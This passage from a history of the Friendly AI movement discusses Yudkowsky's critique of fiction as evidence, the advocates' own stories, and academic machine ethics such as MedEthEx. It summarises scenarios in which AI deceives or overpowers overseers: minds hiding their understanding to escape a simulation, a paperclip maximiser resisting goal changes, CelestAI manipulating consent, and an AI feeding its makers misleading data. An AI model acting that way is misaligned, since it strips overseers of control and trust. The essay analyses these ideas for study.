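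Yudkowsky thought such corrections were not enough, because forecasters assign probabilities to many possible outcomes, while a novelist has to choose one. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien spacecraft with a 30% probability of carrying a titanium sword, a 20% probability of carrying a crowbar and a 45% probability of carrying a black discus from Stonehenge. Novelists have to fill a story with specific details they have no evidence for, and a short title then makes those details feel like a single idea.

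Stories are invented, so even three films about robot uprisings provide no evidence of what machines might do. Yudkowsky's example was the Borg, the half-mechanical villains of *Star Trek*. After seeing a few of them on screen, viewers expect real people with computers connected to their brains to be cold and to walk heavily.

He also argued that starting from a film skips most of the work of forecasting. He called the future in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, a "100-bit proposition". One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a claim. If a scenario is so detailed that its odds start at 1 to 2^100, then 98 bits of evidence raise them to

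2^98 / 2^100 = 1/4,

or a probability of 20%. Seven more bits raise the odds to 2^7 × 1/4 = 32 to 1, or about 97%. Nearly all the evidence goes into making the scenario worth discussing in the first place. Someone who opens the conversation by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules has none of it. The figure of 100 bits is only illustrative, since nobody can count the possible futures, but the argument works for any large number.

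The film then determines which questions people ask. *The Matrix* makes them wonder who will win the war between humans and machines, and who ought to. They don't think about how many kinds of mind an AI could have, how much depends on how it starts out, or whether a superintelligence would need to fight a war. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.* He compared this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, a question that leaves out every other option.

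Yudkowsky noted that nobody who had seen the *Terminator* films hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date the films give for a nuclear war. Yet when someone mentioned building a very smart AI, people would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet. Yudkowsky had made the same mistake himself when someone cited a rather weak character in one of Vinge's novels as evidence that brain-computer interfaces would not add much intelligence. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending someone who did not exist.

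His argument that invented events are not observations is sound and doesn't depend on psychology. His claim about the damage films do has less support. He wrote that glimpsing a single word can shift people's estimates of probability, and asked how much havoc a two-hour film could cause, but he cited no experiment with films. He did accept a novelist's choices as some evidence of what the novelist expects, which matters for Vinge, who also made forecasts.

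Critics of the movement soon noticed its warnings against science fiction. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a post on a blog hostile to futurists, repeated a reader's complaint that the "latest gambit" of the movement's hard core was to dismiss all science fiction as irrational. The blogger took this to refer to Anissimov and Yudkowsky.

### Film robots and the paperclip maximiser

Yudkowsky also complained that film robots have human motives, and Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman quoted him on this in *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* (The New Atlantis, 2011). He thought it "outright silly" to expect even an AI that was trying to exterminate humanity to make speeches comparing people to the dinosaurs, which only "Evil Hollywood AIs" did. As in *Creating Friendly AI*, he traced such plots to human instincts, in this case the resentment of exploitation that people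 evolved while living in tribes.

A machine without resentment can still be dangerous. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had already given the best-known illustration, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would seek more energy and raw material to turn into paperclips, and it would improve itself so that it could make more of them. It would resist anyone who tried to give it another goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Eventually it would convert the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. People would die because the machine would use the resources they live on.

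The paperclip maximiser is an argument for premise 3, that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. It assumes that such a machine can exist and that nobody could stop it, without estimating how likely this is. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips are a useful example because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, paperclips arouse no strong feelings. The argument would be the same with postage stamps. By contrast, the plot of *The Terminator* depends on the machines having a reason to treat people as enemies.

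The example also has drawbacks. An article that Innovation Toronto reposted as *Frankenstein's paperclips* called the scenario "apparently silly" before explaining the serious point. The example may also suggest that the danger comes from foolish goals, although Yudkowsky's quarrel with Hibbard had been over a goal that sounded kind.

The story of a machine that consumes the world to make paperclips is also science fiction, and Bostrom's paper reappeared in 2009 in an anthology called *Science Fiction and Philosophy*. The advocates also kept borrowing from films. In 2014 a group of scientists tied a newspaper warning to the film *Transcendence*. Yudkowsky later replaced one film comparison with another that fitted his argument better. *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2016) reported that he said at a conference in New York in 2016 that AI run amok would look less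 like the Terminator than like the overeager broom that Mickey Mouse brings to life.

### The advocates' stories

Yudkowsky published "That Alien Message" on Overcoming Bias in May 2008. It takes place in a world where the average person is about as clever as a gifted person in ours. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and humanity spends generations decoding it. People work out that they live in a simulation and that the beings running it think far more slowly than they do. They also work out the physical laws of the beings' world. They hide how much they understand, trick the beings into building something for them, and take over the outside world.

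The reader of Yudkowsky's story has been cheering for the AI. The story retells Vinge's story of the prisoner with slow-thinking masters at greater length and adds a second lesson, that a sufficiently intelligent mind could learn a great deal from very little evidence. It makes that idea easy to imagine but doesn't prove it, because Yudkowsky invented both the message and the physics and could decide that the message contained enough information to reveal the physics. A real AI might need experiments that take time and that people could notice.

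In "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), a human starship meets two alien species. The first eats most of its own conscious children and regards this as the basis of morality. The second has abolished pain, is horrified that humans have not, and proposes to alter all three species so that they can live together. In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, humanity submits to the change. In the other, the crew destroys an inhabited star system to cut the second species off from the rest of humanity.

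The story's lesson is about values, and its plot does not centre on a superintelligent machine. Both alien species are intelligent, neither is malicious, and each finds human morality wrong. A reader who hoped that any advanced mind would come to agree with us has to explain why these would. The second species is more useful to the advocates because it is kind. Many readers would hate to live in the future it offers, and others may wonder whether that reaction is right. The story works as long as the reader cannot say what would rule such aliens out, even if none exist.

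Yudkowsky published the much longer *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015. The Listener put it at 2,000 pages and listed its subjects as logic, cognitive psychology, game theory and rationalist thought. In this version, Harry was raised by a scientist and investigates magic by experiment.

In an early chapter, Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a rule, and asks her to discover it by suggesting other sets of three. She suggests sets that fit her guess, hears "yes" each time, and announces the wrong rule. The actual rule is that the numbers must be in increasing order, which she missed because she tested only sets that she expected to get a "yes". The puzzle comes from a real psychology experiment, and readers can check Yudkowsky's account by trying it on their friends.

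AI hardly appears in the novel. The inscription on a magic mirror includes the words "coherent extrapolated volition" written backwards. This was Yudkowsky's name for the goal he had proposed for a Friendly AI in 2004, but most newcomers would have taken it for decoration. The novel served the advocates as the Sequences did, by teaching people to reason first and leaving the argument about AI for later.

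*Friendship is Optimal* (2012) is about AI throughout. Its author, who wrote under the name Iceman, was not on the Institute's staff. The story is set among fans of the cartoon *My Little Pony*. A games company builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online pony world and gives it the goal of satisfying human values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI takes this literally and persuades people to let it copy their minds into the game, where they live as ponies and are mostly very happy. It then dismantles the Earth to build more computers and treats alien life that falls outside its definition of "human" as raw material.

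Iceman's story illustrates a badly specified goal better than the paperclip maximiser does, because CelestAI's designer was careful and nearly succeeded. CelestAI is not allowed to alter anyone's mind without consent, so it becomes extremely good at obtaining consent. In the same year, Hibbard gave up his design because an AI might modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Iceman's story shows how a persuasive enough machine could still do this under a rule requiring consent, which looks like an obvious fix. Iceman assumes without argument that a machine could be that persuasive.

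### Readers who came through Harry Potter

In LessWrong's annual survey, the share of readers who said they had first found the site through the Harry Potter story rose for two years in a row.

| Year | People who answered the survey | Came through the Harry Potter story | Came through a link on another blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 196 (18.0%) | 23.8% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 262 (22.1%) | 23.5% |
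| 2013 | 1,636 | 400 (24.4%) | 22.8% |

By 2013 it was the most common answer, ahead of other blogs, friends and search engines. The novel's admirers may have been more likely to answer the surveys. The surveys also missed anyone who enjoyed the novel but never visited LessWrong. That group could be large, since *HP: Methods of Rationality review statistics* counted 33,332 reviews on a fan fiction site by 2017, although one reader could leave many.

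The story reached a somewhat different audience. It had brought in 33% of the women who answered the 2011 survey and 17% of the men. In the 2012 data, readers who came through the story were about 24 on average, four years younger than the rest, and 52% of them were students, compared with 37% of the others. They got 64% of four reasoning questions right, about the same as other newcomers (66%), while readers from the Overcoming Bias days got 74%.

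None of this shows that the story made anyone worry about AI. In the 2012 survey, 13.5% of all respondents chose unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, far fewer than chose an engineered pandemic. The Listener pointed out that people who enjoy the novel can donate to MIRI, but that is not evidence that many have.

The novel also did little to improve the reputation that Jonah S. had worried about. One LessWrong reader observed that when *The New Yorker* mentioned Yudkowsky, it described the fan fiction and almost nothing else. A respondent to the 2012 survey called the site a "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter".

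### Zendegi and The New Atlantis

The Australian novelist Greg Egan made fun of the advocates in *Zendegi* (2010). *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, a LessWrong post, quotes the main passages. In them a stranger, Nate Caplan, tells Nasim, a scientist, that his IQ is 160 and offers her half a million dollars to be the first person whose brain she copies into a computer. *Greg Egan’s 2010 novel, Zendegi, has a few scenes satirizing rationalists* includes a longer extract, in which he shouts the name of his blog, Overpowering Falsehood, as she pushes the door shut on him.

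The novel also features a Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which plans to build an AI that designs a better successor, with each successor doing the same until "a being of truly God-like powers" emerges within weeks or hours. A billionaire leaves the project his fortune in the hope of immortality. He dies disappointed, and the project spends five billion dollars on salaries and empty talk. The LessWrong post's author could not tell whether Egan meant the staff to be frauds or to have fooled themselves.

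Egan invented the project's failure, as Hollywood invented Skynet, so it is not evidence that the real Institute wasted its donors' money. The fictional project's budget was also about nine thousand times the Institute's 2009 budget. Karnofsky did the Institute more damage two years after Egan's satire by asking what it had achieved. The same reviewer called the satire "a bit feeble" and doubted that it would hurt its targets. Egan's later story "Death and the Gorgon" came closer to hurting them. *Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”*, written by a member of the subculture, said that the story's complaints about hubris, deception and wasted money "resonated".

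According to the LessWrong post, Yudkowsky admired Egan enormously and had said that Egan's novel *Diaspora* "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity". This was more awkward for him than anything in the satire, because he had warned against letting novelists do one's thinking.

Keiper and Schulman attacked Friendly AI in *The New Atlantis*, a journal on technology and society. They quoted a definition of a friendly machine as one that does what people ask, causes no involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of personal environment, and tries to act when it sees these things happening. They considered this almost identical to Asimov's first two laws of robotics, except that the machine is supposed to want to obey.

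Their test case is a robot babysitter. A child asks for ice cream, and nothing in the definition forbids giving it. But the robot knows that fat and sugar carry risks, and that too little fat is also bad for children. The right answer may depend on whether the child has already eaten dinner, or is very sad. If the child wants to climb a tree, the robot has to weigh a broken arm against the value of learning to take risks. In another case, an armed robot sees one person about to shoot another and can prevent it only by shooting first. The robot breaks the definition whether it shoots or not. Predicting the consequences more accurately would not help, because people disagree about how to value them.

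This is a strong objection to any fixed list of harms. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's *Collective Volition*, which Keiper and Schulman did not discuss, because that proposal would have the machine work out people's preferences instead of following a list. But the proposal depends on those preferences agreeing to some extent, and the gunman and the babysitter are reasons to doubt that they would.

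Keiper and Schulman understood the danger less well. They wrote that Friendly AI theorists considered robots just as likely to be benevolent as malevolent, and that Yudkowsky imagined machines too mature to care about wiping people out. But that same indifference makes a paperclip maximiser lethal. They still ended up close to Yudkowsky's position. They argued that a being without longings very similar to ours "cannot be our friend", and he feared superintelligence for much the same reason.

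### Do stories change what people believe about AI?

Yudkowsky assumed that films mislead people about AI, and the advocates hoped their own stories would do the opposite. Two recent studies address related questions, but neither tested fiction about AI.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two pre-registered randomised experiments in which people wrote stories with an AI system about their own lives under possible future policies. One experiment concerned science funding and the other satellite cybersecurity. The stories reliably made distant consequences feel close. Attitudes to policy changed substantially on satellite cybersecurity but only weakly on science funding, and they changed more among people who knew less about the subject beforehand.

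If the result applies to AI, a vivid story might affect newcomers more than people who already follow the subject, and it might frighten them without changing what they want done. But the participants wrote part of each story and appeared in it, so the experiments are poor evidence of how people respond to watching *The Terminator* or reading about CelestAI.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) dealt with existential risk from AI but used no fiction. AI experts each read one of four passages, chosen at random. One was by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and another was Joy's essay from 2000. A third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which the study included for its vivid near-future scenario. The last was a *Wired* article about AI that avoided existential risk. The study can compare these four texts, but it cannot isolate the effect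 of a story because they also differ in author, argument and age. A direct test would present the same argument as a story to one group and as an essay to another, then ask both groups some weeks later how probable they think the risk is.

### Teaching with fiction and treating it as evidence

The babysitter and the gunman are also fictional, but Keiper and Schulman don't generalise from them. Each example poses a problem that readers can think through for themselves, whether or not the robot is real. Yudkowsky's stories are consistent with his 2007 argument when they work the same way, as do Hermione's puzzle and "Three Worlds Collide", which leaves readers to decide what they think of the aliens.

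"That Alien Message" is harder to defend. Readers may finish it convinced that a fast, clever mind would defeat its jailers, though it does so in the story only because Yudkowsky wrote it that way. A LessWrong reader later made this complaint about a fictional dialogue on AI that Yudkowsky had introduced as non-fiction in a fictional frame. The reader objected that one character loses the argument because of events in the plot, and called this generalising from fictional evidence.

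In his essay, Yudkowsky not only warned people against counting stories as evidence but also wrote that any influence other than evidence makes judgement worse on average. He asked of films, "why invite the vampire into your house?" By that standard, a 2,000-page novel about a likeable boy who thinks like its author is worse than a two-hour film. Yudkowsky did not follow this stricter rule as a writer or as a reader of Egan, and the example of *Diaspora* suggests that he was right not to. A novel can give someone an idea worth investigating, as long as they then look for evidence elsewhere.

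## 2000 to 2014: advocates and academic machine ethics

From about 2000, philosophers and computer scientists at universities developed machine ethics as a research field. Like Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, they asked how to make machines treat humans well, and they agreed that the Three Laws of Robotics were not good enough. But they wrote about hospital software and military robots, while the Institute wrote about a self-improving machine that nobody yet knew how to build. For most of the decade, the two groups took little notice of each other.

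### How the field began

The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall put his essay "Ethics for Machines" on the web in 2000 and gave out paper copies at a Foresight Institute conference. He recalled in the Foresight Institute's *First machine ethics book* that the first poll on the institute's news site was about whether he should expand the essay into a book. He did, publishing it as *Beyond AI* in 2007. Hall suggested that machines might turn out more moral than people, partly because crime among humans falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm later objected that a machine's intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human brains and societies that might explain that correlation.

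In 2000, the philosopher Colin Allen published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. The paper discussed a Moral Turing Test, which a machine passes if it can answer moral questions as people do. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox credit Allen, Varner and Zinser with noticing that people make moral mistakes even by their own standards, so a perfect imitator would make the same ones. Yampolskiy and Fox added that the test measures whether a machine can predict moral judgements, which it could do without being motivated to act on them.

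Machine ethics had its first large meeting in 2005, at a symposium of the AAAI, the main American society for AI research. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen edited the papers. Hibbard submitted his plan for a public movement to a machine ethics symposium that year, but most of the field's work was far more modest. A collected volume, *Machine Ethics*, followed in 2011.

The best-known book is *Moral Machines* (2009), by Allen and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale who had earlier founded two computer consulting companies. They argued that programs were already making decisions that harm or help people, and that programmers could no longer predict how complicated systems would respond to new inputs. One of their examples was the American blackout of 2003, when software at power plants began shutting them down and left people almost no time to intervene. In their sense,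 an artificial moral agent only has to monitor its own behaviour for the harm it may cause and the duties it may neglect, and does not have to be conscious or have free will.

In a talk on the book, Wallach (2010) described the main ways to build a moral machine. In a top-down design, engineers choose an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or the Ten Commandments, and program the machine to apply it. In a bottom-up design, the machine acquires acceptable behaviour gradually, through simulated evolution or by learning as a child does. A hybrid combines the two. Wallach and Allen doubted that a pure top-down design could work, because applying a whole theory takes too long for real-time decisions and people's intuitions about right and wrong are too complex to reduce to one consistent set of laws.

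The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought they had given up on top-down design too early. Two computer scientists, Pereira and Saptawijaya, had programmed a principle that seemed to explain the judgements people in many different groups share about runaway trolleys, where saving several people means letting one die. The program could produce reasons that a human could follow. The reviewer also asked why a machine should make moral decisions at all if engineers can design around the need for them. A lift, for example, is a kind of robot train, but it has no trolley problem because its shaft keeps people off the track.

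### A program that learned a rule from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, tried to make ethics precise enough to compute. With Armen, they began with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which favours the action that produces the most pleasure after subtracting displeasure. Users of their program, named Jeremy, rated how pleasant each action would be for each person, from −2 to +2, and how likely this was. The program converted the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplied it by the rating and added up the results for each action. An action that was very likely to delight one person and somewhat likely to slightly annoy another would score (2 × 0.8) + (−1 × 0.5) = 1.1.

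Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, concluded that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person. But they rejected the theory because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They preferred the approach of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm. Any of these duties can be overridden by a stronger one. Ross relied on intuition to judge which duty is stronger in a given case, and they thought this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They wanted a computer to work out a rule for deciding between duties from cases on which ethicists agree.

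Their program, MedEthEx, deals with one dilemma, whether a health worker should accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a treatment she has recommended or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score for each of three duties: avoiding harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. For harm, −2 means the action will probably cause severe, preventable harm, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. For doing good, −2 means the other action would probably have improved the patient's life significantly. For autonomy, accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully the patient's own and +1 if she does not, while trying again always scores −1.

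In the first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. His long-standing religious beliefs forbid medicines. The definitions give these scores:

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | −2 | +2 |
| Doing good | −2 | +2 |
| Respecting autonomy | +2 | −1 |

The ethicists' answer is to accept the patient's decision, because it is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body, even though the columns add up to −2 for accepting and +3 for trying again.

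Giving autonomy more weight would produce the right answer in this case but wrong answers in others. Accepting the refusal is 3 points better than trying again on autonomy and 4 points worse on harm. If *a* is the weight of autonomy and *n* the weight of avoiding harm, then even without counting the duty to do good, accepting scores higher only if 3*a* > 4*n*. In another case, a patient's refusal is not fully his own and risks some harm, and accepting it is 2 points better on autonomy and 2 points worse on harm. If the right answer here is to try again, then 2*a* < 2*n*, so *a* is smaller than *n* and 3*a* cannot be larger than 4*n*. No fixed weights can therefore give the right answer in both cases. The Andersons said that weights were not expressive enough, and instead used inductive logic programming, a method that looks for a logical rule.

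They gave the program four labelled cases, and the same four with the actions swapped as examples of wrong answers. It searched for the most general rule that fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Under the rule it found, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any avoidable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise, the health worker should accept it.

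Under this rule, the worker should accept the religious patient's decision. If fever had confused him, she should try again to change his mind. If a confused patient refused a medicine that could only relieve mild symptoms, she should accept the refusal because little is at stake.

The Andersons counted 18 possible cases, because accepting can score +1 or +2 on autonomy and 0, −1 or −2 on each of the other two duties (2 × 3 × 3). The rule recommends trying again in seven of them and accepting in eleven. Yudkowsky's argument against Hibbard from the same year also applies here. Four labels leave 14 cases open, so 2^14, or 16,384, ways of deciding the rest fit the training data equally well. The program chose one of them because of its bias toward general rules. That is acceptable for MedEthEx because an ethicist can read through the other 14 cases in an afternoon and correct any mistake, but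 nobody could list all the cases that a superintelligence might meet.

The experiment was also limited because its correct answers came from the project's own ethicist and a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. A person still has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous before the program can apply its rule, and this may be the hardest moral judgement in the procedure. In *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) called the program a prototype and a first step. They chose to build an adviser because they expected the public to be more willing to accept a machine that gives moral advice than one that acts on its own.

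### Susan Leigh Anderson on the Three Laws

Susan Leigh Anderson had encountered the same misunderstanding as the Singularity Institute. She wrote in 2008 that once people understood that machine ethics was about the behaviour of machines, they often told her that Asimov had already supplied the ideal rules.

Anderson's objection to the laws differed from the Institute's and came from Asimov's own story "The Bicentennial Man". In the story, two young men bully a gentle and intelligent robot called Andrew and plan to order him to take himself apart. He would have to obey, because the Second Law, obedience, outranks the Third, self-protection. Anderson argued that if Andrew has moral standing, laws that make him a slave are wrong. Even if he has none, she argued, the laws are a bad basis for ethics, because people who get used to mistreating something that resembles a person become more likely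 to mistreat people. Kant had made a similar argument about animals.

The 2004 campaign had argued that the laws would fail to protect humans from machines. Anderson objected that they also leave robots open to mistreatment by people, which she argued is bad for humans as well. Her argument does not assume that the robot resents its treatment, so Yudkowsky's complaint about stories of rebellious slaves does not apply to it. But because nobody could bully a superintelligence, her argument is of little use against the danger he had in mind.

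The Institute and the academics did agree that the laws were insufficient. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton wrote in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009) that machine ethicists widely held this view but did not agree on a replacement. The proposals ranged from Kant's categorical imperative and the Golden Rule to breeding populations of programs for "survival of the most moral".

### Two literatures that rarely cited each other

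In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that there were no major works to cite. If he meant works on superintelligence, he overlooked Hibbard's book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002). If he meant works on ethical machines in general, he also overlooked the volume of papers from the 2005 AAAI symposium.

In a 2011 draft history of Friendly AI, Muehlhauser described machine ethics as work on less powerful machines and admitted that Friendly AI researchers did not regularly cite it. His example was "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", a chapter by the philosopher Bostrom and Muehlhauser's colleague Yudkowsky. Bostrom and Yudkowsky recommend *Moral Machines* as a comprehensive survey but cite no other work from machine ethics.

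A reader of Muehlhauser's draft suggested that Friendly AI researchers wanted ethics to be part of the system's own goals, while machine ethicists mostly wanted to attach a separate ethical module to a system that already worked. This description of machine ethics fits MedEthEx, which ranks actions that somebody else has proposed, but not bottom-up designs, in which the machine's experience shapes all of its behaviour.

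The last chapter of Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* opens with the Singularity and the difficulty of ensuring that very intelligent machines are friendly. But they also wrote in that chapter that there were very few articles on building moral decision-making into machines compared with the large amount of writing on speculative futures. Critics complained that the book had not given Friendly AI its due.

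The two men answered in a later chapter for the collection *Robot Ethics*. They placed their project between computer scientists still struggling with basic problems and people who expected human-like or superhuman machines soon. They acknowledged the Singularity Institute's concern that machines smarter than humans threatened human existence, and Yudkowsky's work on stable goal systems. If he succeeded, they wrote, the result would obviously be valuable for artificial moral agents. But nobody knew whether he would, or what else engineers would have to invent to use such a theory, so any discussion of applying it was speculative for the moment. They said the same about advanced machine learning.

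This was a fair answer about what engineers could use in 2009, but it did not address the Institute's argument for starting early, which was that the theory might take decades and people might not get a second attempt. Some of the Institute's readers sided with Wallach and Allen anyway. One proposed first building an AI less intelligent than a human and studying how it worked. Another reader replied that it would be hard to tell how intelligent a program was without running it, and that a clever one might give its makers misleading data.

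Colin Allen wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines*, a December 2011 essay for the *New York Times*, that machines that follow moral principles seemed "as remote today as the word 'robot' is old". He was sceptical about the Singularity and thought that friendly AI would require much scientific progress in several fields. His main complaint was that believers in the Singularity assumed that intelligence is fundamentally computation, an assumption that newer work on the brain and on bodies in their environments had made less certain.

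### How accurately each side described the other

Allen wrote that the "techno-optimists" among believers in the Singularity expected superhuman machines to be essentially friendly. His remark would fit some admirers of Kurzweil, but it was never the Institute's view. Yudkowsky had argued since 2001 that machines would not be friendly unless somebody designed them to be. Allen carefully limited his claim to some believers, but he did not tell his newspaper readers that others feared the Singularity. His earlier chapter with Wallach had plainly stated that some believers feared it.

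Wallach and Allen made a smaller mistake in that chapter when they described the Institute as committed to mathematical models that would yield probabilistic predictions about the future of AI. Some of its staff did make forecasts, but Friendly AI was a design problem.

Both sides also blurred the difference between the two fields. Wallach listed "friendly AI" among the names for his subject, along with "machine morality" and "robo-ethics". Anissimov, who had run the campaign against Asimov's laws, called *Moral Machines* the first published book exclusively about Friendly AI. Hall corrected him only about which book came first, saying that *Beyond AI* had dealt with "these issues" two years earlier. According to *Machine ethics*, an old Wikipedia article, Oxford University Press advertised *Moral Machines* as the first book on building artificial moral agents, a much better description of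 its contents.

The harshest description of machine ethics came from the advocates' side, from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Institute. They wrote that most papers in the field did little more than argue over which traditional school of ethics to install in machines. This is unfair to the Andersons, who had written a working program, published its method and explained why the traditional theories were not enough. Yampolskiy and Fox also wrote that the field discussed machines of roughly human intelligence or below, which is mostly correct.

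The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who belonged to neither camp, thought Allen had set the field the wrong task. He wrote to Allen that people do not decide what is appropriate by applying principles. A jury can recognise negligence, for example, even though no general test for it exists. A tiny difference between two situations can also change the right response. Dancy thought machines would need similar judgement and might acquire it by learning from cases, as children do. Allen largely agreed. He treated ethical theories as rules of thumb that point to features worth checking, such as people's welfare.

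Dancy's point resembles the Institute's claim that human values are too complex to write down. But Dancy was hopeful, because he thought nobody needed to write them down. The Institute would answer, as Yudkowsky answered Hibbard, that a machine can learn the wrong lesson from correctly labelled cases.

### Four assumptions and a different kind of machine

The Institute's first serious attempt to address machine ethicists was a three-page paper at a computing and philosophy conference in Tokyo in October 2009. Its authors were Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, who were visiting fellows at the Institute. They granted that machine ethics suited the near future well, and then listed four assumptions that would fail for a superintelligence:

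1. Humans design the machine, and it cannot change its own design. A superintelligence might be able to rewrite itself, so it needs goals that it would not want to replace.
2. Humans are more powerful than the machine, so they can give it reasons to cooperate. A superintelligence could impose its own preferences by force, so it has to want what humanity wants for its own sake.
3. Engineers can test the machine in conditions much like those in which it will work. As a machine grows more capable, its knowledge, surroundings and opportunities change, and motives that used to produce harmless behaviour may produce a catastrophe.
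4. Engineers can improve the machine step by step while people supervise it. An intelligence explosion could leave it free to act on whatever goals it had at the time.

This was a much better approach than telling machine ethicists that their field was wrong. They could check which assumptions a particular project relied on. MedEthEx relies on all four, which is safe because it is an adviser with three duties and two options. The paper cites published work that makes the first, third and fourth assumptions, but gives no source for the second.

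The fourth assumption fails only if an intelligence explosion happens, so someone who doubts premise 2 of the general argument can still accept the assumption. The third assumption is much weaker, because a machine can meet conditions that its testers did not foresee even without an intelligence explosion.

Shulman and colleagues also concluded that a superintelligence would have to be close to what the philosopher Gary Drescher called a choice machine, with values that "fully reflect those of humanity". A choice machine compares possible outcomes and picks the action likely to lead to the best one, while a situation-action machine follows rules about what to do when something happens. A car that brakes whenever its sensor detects an obstacle is a situation-action machine. Its purpose, protecting people, exists only in its designers' minds, so it cannot improvise when braking would cause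 a crash. A choice machine can improvise because it represents the purpose itself.

Much depends on the word "fully". A rule-following machine with a slightly wrong rule tends to fail clumsily and in one place, as Speedy did in "Runaround", but a choice machine such as the paperclip maximiser competently pursues slightly wrong values wherever it goes.

In a companion paper, *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) examined the proposal of some machine ethicists to build machines on consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. They showed that these theories contain many "free variables", points on which people's intuitions conflict, and that a designer would have to give each one a value before a machine could calculate anything. They advised the field to draw on moral psychology.

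The philosopher David Chalmers brought the subject to a larger academic audience in 2010 with "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which then planned an issue of replies. Chalmers asked whether a superintelligence would necessarily come to value morality for its own sake, and proposed keeping new AIs in simulated worlds until people understood how they tended to behave. He also warned against a machine that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values". Hibbard abandoned his design two years later because it had this flaw.

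### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm examined the machine ethicists' proposals in more detail in their 2012 chapter and tested them with a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. They called the genie a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what it is told.

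The genie is dangerous because of its superpower, which lets it reach a goal by methods no human would expect, and its literalness, which makes it act on the exact specification and ignore the common sense that people leave unstated. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it may fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating the same moment. If you tell it to minimise suffering, it may kill everyone painlessly. If you tell it to satisfy people's desires, it may rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground, because that is easier than satisfying their existing desires, some of which conflict.

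Muehlhauser and Helm rejected rules for much the same reasons that Yudkowsky and Anissimov had given against Asimov's laws. They added that a machine could escape its rules by building another machine without them. They also rejected learning from cases, because a superintelligence would create situations unlike any in its training.

They admitted that they had not tested every theory, and invited readers to try the rest. The untested theories included Ross's duties, which the Andersons used in the field's best-developed program. That program's rule probably fails as well. A genie that cared about harm, benefit and autonomy would have a reason to change patients so that they never refused treatment, unless someone had defined autonomy well enough to rule that out.

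But the Andersons never proposed to enforce their rule throughout the universe. The genie example shows that a theory would make a bad permanent and unlimited law. Working as such a law is a much harsher standard than giving a doctor useful advice. Whether it is the right standard depends on premise 4, that nobody could stop or correct a capable machine. Someone who doubts that premise can accept everything Muehlhauser and Helm wrote about the genie and continue with machine ethics as before.

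They had better evidence that people do not know their own values. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers secretly handed some of them the other photograph. Few of these men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. One liked "her smile", although he had picked a solemn woman. If people invent reasons in this way, a designer cannot learn what they value simply by asking them.

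Muehlhauser and Helm suggested giving a machine the values that people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. If someone wants cake but wishes they didn't, the machine would respect the second wish. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal rests on the same idea. Muehlhauser and Helm listed its unsolved problems, including whose values to use, how to calculate the better ones, and whether different people's values would agree. Their thought experiment gave people fifty years to prepare an exact formula for a genie. They did not have such a formula either, so they were comparing finished theories with an unfinished one.

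### Safety engineering as an alternative

Yampolskiy and Fox proposed to replace much of this with "AI Safety Engineering". They wanted machines that were stable and safe by design, preferably with a mathematical proof, and that kept human-friendly values even while improving themselves. They preferred this to machines that deliberate about right and wrong and reach uncertain answers.

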